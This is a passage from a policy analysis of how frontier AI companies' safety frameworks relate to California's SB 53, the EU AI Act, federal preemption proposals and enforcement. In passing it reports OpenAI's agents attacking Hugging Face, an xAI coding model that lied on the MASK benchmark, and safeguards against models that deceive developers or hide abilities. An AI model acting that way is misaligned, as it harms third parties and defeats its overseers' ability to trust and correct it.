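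Negligence suits come only after someone has suffered harm, which is also when a certifier is most likely to lose its licence. Supporters can reply that companies act earlier because they anticipate the cost. A safeguard that removes a 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion in damages is worth $100 million to a company that could pay. But a company with $2 billion could not lose more than that, so the same safeguard is worth only $20 million to it. The incentive is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Ball's $500 million limit would restore liability for the largest harms, but a company still could not pay more than it has.

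Cato values the accord partly because outside evaluators may discover flaws in a company's process before anyone is harmed, and Ball intends his annual audits to do the same. But neither the accord nor SB 813 gives an auditor power to stop a release. Under Ball's proposal, a developer that lost its certificate could still release the model and accept the risk of lawsuits.

California is considering closer supervision. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state officials to work with national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies. The report will also consider independent verification of developers' safety frameworks and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. An auditor inside the company could notice a danger before a release. A developer might let an auditor in voluntarily, but without a legal duty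 it could ask the auditor to leave.

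## Conflicts between a developer's framework and a statute

A developer's safety framework sometimes differs from a statute that applies to the developer. The framework may be stricter, for instance if the company promises a test that the law does not require, or less strict, if the company omits a test that the law does require. The two may also be incompatible, so that the company cannot follow one without breaking the other.

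A company has to choose between its framework and a statute only when it cannot comply with both. If one is merely stricter than the other, the company can satisfy both by following the stricter one. True conflicts are probably rare, because developers mostly use frameworks to promise extra caution, which few laws forbid. Conflicts are most likely to arise over information. For example, a company might promise to publish test results and then learn that export control law requires it to keep some of them secret.

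### The rule under each arrangement

Under unification, the public standard prevails in every conflict. A stricter company rule is an internal policy that the company may follow or drop. Following a laxer rule is no defence for breaching the standard, and if a company rule is incompatible with the standard, the company must follow the standard.

Under integration, the framework gets its legal force from the statute, so the statute should prevail over a promise that conflicts with it or falls below a legal minimum, while a promise stricter than the law requires is enforceable. California and the EU apply only parts of this rule. SB 53 sets almost no minimum for frameworks, and a signatory of the EU code does not break the law merely by breaking a stricter promise.

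Under coexistence, the developer has to obey the statute regardless of what it has written in its framework. A stricter promise remains voluntary, subject to the law on deception and negligence. Allott's definition requires removing contradictions, which is easier with AI frameworks than it was with customary law because a court will enforce the statute and the developer can quickly rewrite its promise.

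### One release under three arrangements

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have two independent reviewers examine any model above its biological-risk threshold before release, and to publish all their results. The statute requires a specific test that neither reviewer plans to run. It might also either allow or require the developer to withhold details that could help someone make a weapon.

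| Question | Unification | Integration | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer run the specified test? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it complete both reviews? | No | Yes, while the promise is in its framework | Not under the statute, but it may not claim a review that never happened |
| Must it publish everything if the statute allows withholding? | No | Probably, unless the statutory permission overrides the promise | Not under the statute |
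| Must it publish everything if the statute requires withholding? | No, it must withhold the details | No, it must withhold the details | No, it must withhold the details |
| May it delete the second review a week before release? | Yes, because the promise had no legal force | It depends on the rule for amendments | Yes, if it follows its own procedure |

The three arrangements lead to the same result for the specified test and for details that the law requires the developer to withhold. They differ on promises that go beyond the law. Under integration, there is some doubt about whether the developer must publish details that the law allows but does not require it to withhold. The developer could argue that it may still withhold them, and a regulator could reply that the developer gave up that permission by promising to publish everything.

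A developer can avoid this dispute by writing exceptions into its framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models but allows it to redact them for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or privacy. When the company submits a report for external review, it redacts only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers then comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version are reasonable. The developer in the invented case could do the same and still have outsiders scrutinize its sensitive results, if the secrecy law let the reviewers see them.

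### Deleting the second review

If the developer deletes the second review a week before release, the result under integration depends on who controls amendments. Under SB 53, the developer could release the model before telling the public about the change, but it would have to disclose the change and its reasons within 23 days of the release. In the meantime, it could not claim that two reviewers had examined the model.

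A signatory of the EU code would have to send the amended framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, so officials would probably have it by the release date. They could ask how one review satisfied Article 55, but they could not veto the change. The agency in Braithwaite's proposal could have refused the deletion.

Under unification, the developer can freely delete its own promise, but it would still have to complete two reviews if the public standard required them.

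Under coexistence, only the company's own procedure applies, and it may be stricter than the law. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires board approval for any change, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, allows 30 days to publish a material change, as California does. In the invented case, the public would have learned of the change before the release under Anthropic's procedure, but might not have under OpenAI's.

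### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic separated its compliance framework from its voluntary policy shortly before SB 53 took effect. It announced that the new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's post about the 2026 revision, also cites the compliance framework as part of the company's response to New York's RAISE Act and the EU code.

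Anthropic says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI models, and loss of control. It describes capability tiers and how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Much of this developed from practices the company already followed under its voluntary policy.

The Responsible Scaling Policy contains further commitments that Anthropic did not list when it described the compliance framework:

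- a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including whether the benefits justify them;
- external review of a report that covers a highly capable model and leaves significant information out of the public version;
- a roughly annual check by a third party on whether the company followed the policy's procedures;
- a promise to delay a highly capable model in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

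The voluntary policy can be less strict than SB 53 because it concerns larger disasters. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves SB 53's numerical definition to separate compliance frameworks. A model that could help an attacker kill 60 people in one incident could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but perhaps not under the voluntary policy.

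### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | "Baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU |
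| Models covered | Not tied to a legal computing threshold | Frontier models under SB 53 and models with systemic risk under the AI Act |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| When OpenAI must act | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" | More safeguards before release if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level |

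OpenAI's governance framework defines biological danger in nearly the same way as its Preparedness Framework, with "High" as the second of three tiers and "Critical" as the third. The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed more, because the governance framework does not tie specific safeguards to any tier. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and commits not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. The governance framework has no equally explicit version of the Preparedness Framework's commitment to have safeguards in place during development at the "Critical" level.

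The governance framework is broader in other ways. It covers manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must consider, although OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory. OpenAI's compliance framework, like Anthropic's, is therefore not simply a subset of its voluntary one.

### Which document governs

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a general rule for which of its documents prevails. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" its voluntary policy. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which does not help an employee who finds that they differ. Following the stricter instruction usually resolves the difference, but neither company requires this.

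A regulator would naturally start with the governance framework, which OpenAI expressly designates as its framework under SB 53. California's attorney general might still argue that the voluntary policy also counts, since it too is a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI would reply that the legal duty applies only to the document it published to comply with the statute. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's designation would settle the matter.

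Cross-references add to the uncertainty. In the governance framework, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. A prosecutor could argue that this makes the appendix legally binding, while OpenAI could answer that it was only pointing readers to background.

### One document for several laws

Other developers have not followed Anthropic and OpenAI in keeping a separate compliance document. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, notes that Google has no such document. The commentary calls the separation at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. It also says that version 3.1 makes it clearer how Google meets some legal obligations, including when it reassesses a new version of a model.

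xAI (2025) declares that its December 2025 framework complies with SB 53. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) also uses terms from the EU code. It is unclear whether Meta now separates voluntary commitments from legal ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists one Meta framework, dated July 2025, and Meta has since published or updated a fuller one.

Using a single document for both voluntary and statutory commitments gives outsiders one set of promises to check, but it also exposes more of those promises to legal action. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that in February 2026 Google released a much-improved "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini model without publishing new risk evaluations. Google's framework promised evaluations for updates with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".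 A spokesperson said the evaluations of an earlier model applied, and later added that Google had run further ones. If the framework is also Google's compliance framework under SB 53, a regulator could ask whether those evaluations fulfilled a legal duty. If it were only a voluntary policy, the regulator would have to rely on more general law.

OpenAI also uses one document, its governance framework, as both its full framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that it provides under the EU code. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible in the EU.

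The EU code imposes no obligations of its own, but OpenAI has copied some of the code's measures into its governance framework, including a written justification for accepting a model's risks and the conditions under which that justification would fail. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so California's attorney general could arguably enforce those measures where they concern catastrophic risk. A developer worried about this could label each passage of its framework with the law it is meant to satisfy, as OpenAI does for the EU rule on updating model reports.

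### Whether legal force drives promises out

Once a promise becomes legally binding, the developer has a reason to move it into a document that the law does not enforce. In the hypothetical case, the company could keep the specified test in its compliance framework and put the second review in a voluntary policy. It would still advertise two reviews, but the attorney general could no longer penalise it solely for missing one.

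A company might want to avoid a dispute like the one OpenAI faced over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's safety report, describes the launch as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required safeguards against a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. It argued that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not applying them.

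OpenAI denied a watchdog's claim that it had violated California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026). The company called the wording of its Preparedness Framework ambiguous and said the framework required the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

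OpenAI published the governance framework three months later. It does not list the safeguards that a "High" cybersecurity classification triggers, so a critic would have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate". The timing does not prove that the dispute caused the change. The EU's enforcement powers were due to begin in August, which gave OpenAI another reason to publish a document for regulators.

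Gallagher, writing for the same watchdog group, similarly criticizes Anthropic's documents as a "dual-track system" in which the detailed commitments are voluntary and the binding ones are vague. In her view, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to safeguards, which could be true even if the framework doesn't commit the company to any particular safeguard.

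The fine gives a large company only a weak reason to separate its documents. A company that saw a 20 per cent chance of missing the second review, and expected the maximum penalty of $1 million if it did, would face an expected fine of $200,000. An investigation, an official finding of illegality and the use of that finding in other lawsuits could cost it far more. Even so, at least Google and xAI kept a single document under the same Californian law. A company whose framework is already vague has little to gain from a second document. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

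### Whether the split lets companies promise more

Anthropic argues that a separate voluntary policy lets it describe best practice without having to match each statute. This argument has some merit, because SB 53's topics and definitions would clutter a document about existential risk, and a company can experiment with external review before anyone knows how to do it well. Anthropic calls its own review process an experiment.

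OpenAI's public statements have also gone beyond its compliance framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a "safety case", which is a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about a system's risk. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI thought frontier training should be done without live internet access, which SB 53 does not require. But these statements followed the Hugging Face incident, so they are poor evidence that having two documents caused OpenAI to promise more. The company had also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

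The record of voluntary promises is less encouraging. In August 2025, xAI set a rule in its framework against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9 per cent a week later, saying the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anthropic kept its voluntary policy outside its legal obligations, but still dropped the policy's core commitment to pause, the company's most ambitious promise, in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect.

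Making that promise legally binding might not have preserved it either, because SB 53 would have let Anthropic drop it from a compliance framework as long as the company explained the change. The split between compliance frameworks and voluntary policies matters more when a company breaks a promise it has not yet withdrawn. Breaking a promise in the compliance framework is itself a violation, but if the promise is in a voluntary policy, the state has to find a misleading statement or a breach of some other law.

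Other laws still have some force. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (August 2026), state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law, through the Hugging Face intrusion. Their warning did not have to depend on which of OpenAI's frameworks was binding. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, so a developer cannot lawfully advertise a second review in its voluntary policy if it has secretly stopped conducting such reviews.

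### Drafting answers

A legislature could treat every published safety commitment on catastrophic risk as part of the compliance framework, whatever the company calls the document. The second review would then bind the developer regardless of which document contained the promise. This would stop companies from moving promises between documents, but it would also give them a reason to publish less. Companies could also rename commitments as goals. Anthropic already distinguishes the two, describing the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments". Courts would have to decide whether a blog post or a remark in an interview counted as a promise.

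A narrower rule could cover only formal policies that senior executives or the board have approved. It would include the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework but leave engineers free to discuss their plans. It should also protect developers who honestly try to meet a commitment and fail, perhaps by letting them mark a commitment as experimental if they report publicly on the result. The law would need to limit which commitments could be marked experimental, or companies would mark their most important safeguards that way.

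Alternatively, the law could leave voluntary policies alone and require each developer to list every commitment in its voluntary policy that it had left out of its compliance framework, and publicly explain why. In the invented case, readers would see at once that the second review was optional. The list would take little effort to produce and would not discourage ambitious promises much, but it would help only if customers, journalists or legislators paid attention to it.

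None of these rules would prevent the deletion a week before release. To prevent it, the statute would need a notice period for changes, or a provision that the framework in force when a model's final testing begins governs its release. An exception could allow urgent changes that make the framework stricter. The law should also provide that a statutory duty to withhold information overrides a developer's promise to publish it, and should require the developer to disclose, where the law permits, that it has withheld something. The developer would then know which rule to follow before it had test results that its framework required it to publish but the law prohibited it from publishing.

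## Conflicts between state, federal and EU requirements

The largest American developers face frontier AI laws in three states and in the EU. Congress could preempt the state laws but not the EU law. Most proposals for "one national standard" would preempt the state laws and still leave each developer to write its own framework.

### What a national standard would replace

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The July text places its main duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the past three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each would have to write, publish and comply with a framework, a duty that repeats SB 53's almost word for word. California sets almost no minimum for the framework's content,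 but the bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set one and require a review of it every year.

The developer would also hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years, would also need a federally licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This is integration in Allott's terms, with a check on adequacy that SB 53 lacks.

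Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States would keep their general laws, such as negligence law, along with rules for businesses that use AI and rules that protect minors. Their attorneys general could also sue under the federal Act if they opted in.

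Anthropic's proposal has a similar structure. The company published a policy framework in June 2026 and later shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The June framework would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft bill would require covered developers to publish their own safety plans, and evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review the companies and their models. The bill would also override some state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. The draft is private and still early, so its terms may change.

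| Proposal | Effect on state rules | Who writes the developer's framework |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Displaces them in three areas, however strict they are | The developer, subject to a federal minimum |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November outline | Displaces only those that are less protective | The developer, as far as the announced changes show |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Displaces some of them in the same three areas | The developer, with review by registered evaluators |

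Federal law could have the government, rather than companies, write more of the safety standards. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Senator Cantwell's plan would have NIST write the standards.

### Full, floor and conflict preemption

Full preemption displaces state rules on a subject even if they are stricter than the federal rule. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is an example, and its preemption clause has no expiry date. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, and the bill would replace that audit with its own and bar Illinois from requiring a stricter one. An earlier House draft from the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

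The wording of the July clause leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing state laws. A state could argue that "new" obligations are only those it adopts after Congress acts. But the clause bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws too. The sponsors' list of targets also supports that reading.

The clause would also create a gap, because it would stop states from imposing these duties on any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal framework duty would cover only large frontier developers. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would apply to developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on computing for all their models in the past year. CSIS thinks this was an attempt to cover cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1. If Congress passed the July text, Michigan could not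 require those developers to disclose their safety practices or undergo audits, and many of them would have no federal framework duty either.

Floor preemption displaces only state rules that are less protective than the federal rule. Under the July text, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California and Illinois usually allow 15 days, so a federal floor at 72 hours would displace their deadline. A state that required a report within 48 hours could keep its rule.

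The comparison would be harder if a state gave developers 15 days to report but covered many more kinds of incident than federal law. If a court compared the two laws clause by clause, developers would have to meet the federal deadline for some incidents and the state's for the rest. If it compared the laws as a whole, one would displace the other, and the court would have to decide whether speed or breadth protects people better. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws count as "more protective".

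Under conflict preemption, a federal law overrides a state law, even without a clause saying so, if nobody can obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on this idea in July 2026, when it sought comment on a policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its Act in May, before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

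These three forms roughly match Allott's degrees, applied to governments instead of companies. Full preemption corresponds to unification, conflict preemption corresponds to coexistence, and a floor falls between the two.

### Trahan's revision and its prospects

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by 29 November, so it is still unclear how a state law would be compared with the federal one under the bill.

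Her other changes would strengthen the federal duties. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says the update would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest developers and require companies to report near misses. If a developer failed to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately, the government could order specific corrections or pause a model. In the same essay, she warns that the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans proposed in 2025 would have wiped out SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audits. Her July bill would also have displaced much of those laws, though in exchange for federal duties. The floor removes most of the inconsistency between that bill and her warning.

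*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* judges that preemption by Congress has become far less likely, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor. A floor should make the FRONTIER Act more attractive to the new majority, but the bill may lose the support of Republicans who backed it as a way to end the patchwork of state laws.

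A Republican state legislator, the head of a technology trade group and the director of EPIC debated preemption in Washington on 1 December. They disagree about most of the substance, but none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### State clauses that accept federal compliance

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted another way to deal with overlapping rules. Each state's law lets a developer satisfy certain state duties by following a federal rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the procedure, which is much the same in all three:

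1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state requirement, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to rely on it files a declaration with the state.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duty for as long as it follows the federal rule.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it has also broken state law.

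California keeps control because its own agency decides whether a federal rule is good enough. If a developer chose to report under the federal rule and filed an incident report late, California could penalise it even if the federal agency did nothing. Because the provision also covers guidance, a non-binding federal document could become binding on a company that chose to follow it.

California's and New York's clauses cover only critical safety incident reports, while Illinois's also covers the framework and the independent audit. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's duties without a preemption clause, and Illinois judged them at least equivalent to its own, a developer could use its federal framework and audit to satisfy Illinois law. In California, it could substitute only its federal incident reports, and its framework would still have to meet SB 53. One carefully drafted framework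 could probably satisfy both federal law and SB 53, but California's attorney general would judge it by California's requirements.

Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses may also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly preempts state laws, because they give regulators a way to ease conflicts between the two. The clauses would matter little if Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which would displace most of the duties they cover. Three agencies could also reach different conclusions about the same federal rule, and a developer would have to keep following the state requirement wherever the agency had refused to accept the federal rule instead.

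### Where the requirements agree and diverge

The basic duties are already similar. CSIS compared nine texts and found that all of them call for a safety framework, its publication at least in part, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all also require security for model weights, although Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law does not. Most protect whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act and the voluntary Seoul commitments do not. The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal have the lightest requirements overall.

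CSIS attributes the similarity between the American bills and the EU code more to the people involved than to Europe exporting its rules. Many of the same companies, researchers and civil society groups worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the code.

The larger differences concern which models, risks and incidents the rules cover.

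| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the AI Office |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control | The same | Also harmful manipulation and risks to fundamental rights |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | No such minimum; one death can be a serious incident |
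| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California and Illinois, 72 hours in New York | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Annual audit in Illinois only | Annual audit, plus an adequacy assessment for the largest developers | Outside evaluation for signatories, with exceptions |

The difference in thresholds could affect many models. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that in May 2026 three models exceeded 10^26 operations and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. The count of three is probably too low, because developers often do not disclose how much computing they use. Anthropic had no model among the three, yet it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53.

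A company can satisfy most of these rules together by following the strictest one, as it can with a framework and a statute. For example, it can report every incident by the earliest deadline, or assess manipulation for the EU and include the result in the framework it publishes in California.

Government secrecy can create a true conflict between US and EU requirements. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The EU's AI Office was trying to test Mythos but had no power to compel access until August. If the US government issued the same order today, the Commission could demand access that US law forbade Anthropic to give. No form of federal preemption would resolve this, because Congress cannot displace European law. Unless the US and the EU agreed on an exception for official testing, Anthropic would have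 to disobey one of them.

### The cost of divergence and the value of experiment

Supporters of full preemption stress the cost of following different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, because the group assumes that companies would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

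Even if one accepts its assumptions, the estimate is weak evidence about frontier safety laws, because it covers state AI legislation in general. The CCIA counted 131 such laws enacted in 2025 alone. At the December debate, Matt Schruers, the association's president, argued more narrowly that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His example was laws that require age verification while restricting the personal data needed to do it. That is a serious problem for a small website, but the frontier laws put their heaviest duties on very large companies, which can afford to file a few similar reports.

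Opponents of preemption answer that states can test different approaches before Congress chooses one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that combined a public safety plan, much like California's, with a child protection plan for popular chatbots. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. He said in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the frontier laws address, to the federal government.

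State laws offer less variety to learn from than supporters of state experimentation suggest. CSIS shows that the states have copied one another closely, down to the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Catastrophes are also too rare to compare how often they happen under each law, but researchers could compare what companies do. If Illinois's auditors found that developers regularly skipped promised tests, for example, legislators would have a reason to doubt California's decision not to require audits.

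That comparison cannot begin until Illinois's audit duty takes effect in 2028. A federal law that fully preempted state laws before then would prevent it, though the law's own national audits would produce some of the same evidence. A federal law that only set minimum requirements would let Illinois keep its audit if it were stricter than the federal one. In the meantime, Congress could reduce most of the paperwork by setting a common format for incident reports, which the states could accept under clauses they have already passed.

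## Which arrangement can be enforced

Settling which rule binds a developer achieves little if nobody can enforce it. Enforcement requires a rule clear enough for outsiders to tell when a developer has broken it, a way to detect violations, someone with the power to act on them, and a penalty that outweighs the developer's gain. A regime that fails on any one of these points is hard to enforce.

| | Mandated standard | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | Voluntary frameworks |
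|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Definite where reliable tests exist | As definite as the developer makes it | A general duty, with detail from the code and the developer | As definite as the developer makes it |
| Detection | Examiners or auditors | Published summaries, incident reports, whistleblowers | Full reports to the AI Office, demands for information, official tests | Whatever the developer publishes or lets outsiders see |
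| Power to act | A regulator, before or after release | The attorney general, after a breach | The Commission, usually after release | Nobody for the promise itself; agencies and courts for deception or harm |
| Sanction | Refusal of release, and fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of turnover, and recall | Damages, court orders, loss of reputation |

The first column describes a regime that no government has yet built for frontier AI. The regimes in the other three columns already operate, and there is some evidence about each.

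### How an unclear promise becomes a legal dispute

In February 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave this clarification in the safety report it published with the model. That report was also meant to show that OpenAI had followed its own rule. The Midas Project replied that a developer that finds its own rule unclear should amend it before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

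SB 53 turned what would have been a dispute about OpenAI's good faith into one about liability. To win, California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the law bound OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework, that the framework required the safeguards, and that OpenAI had not applied them. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, he would also have had to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no definitive test. As far as is publicly known, the state has not brought a case over the release.

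The same safeguards came up again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. By then OpenAI's document under SB 53 was the vaguer Governance Framework, so the statute gave less support to a complaint about these protections than it would have in February.

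A legislature could require courts to read ambiguous wording in a safety framework against the developer that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies and the insurers that drafted them. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, though some would respond by promising less. Without such a rule, a court may well read the ambiguity in the developer's favour, because judges are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking a rule that was open to two readings.

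Public rules can also be hard to enforce, since a duty to be "reasonable" would lead to the same arguments as OpenAI's condition. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk is vague too, but the AI Office can demand the developer's reasoning before deciding whether to act.

### Promises to the White House

The best evidence on whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces comes from an earlier set of White House commitments, which 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done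 what it promised.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent for that average, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

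A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in detail. Some of the 16 companies mostly do not develop models, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. Other scores are too generous. Several companies passed the watermarking indicators because they made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that worked against it.

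The study also lacks a comparison group, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

The commitments that outsiders could not verify matter more for enforcement than the average score. At least 15 months after all but one of the companies had signed, researchers who had read hundreds of documents could not verify nearly half of the companies' commitments. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76 per cent of the scores, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous commitments as a core reason. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion and require companies to report on it, perhaps after six months. The 2026 White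 House accord provides for an outside auditor, but none of its four commitments requires a company to publish what the auditor finds.

### Breaches the developer itself misses

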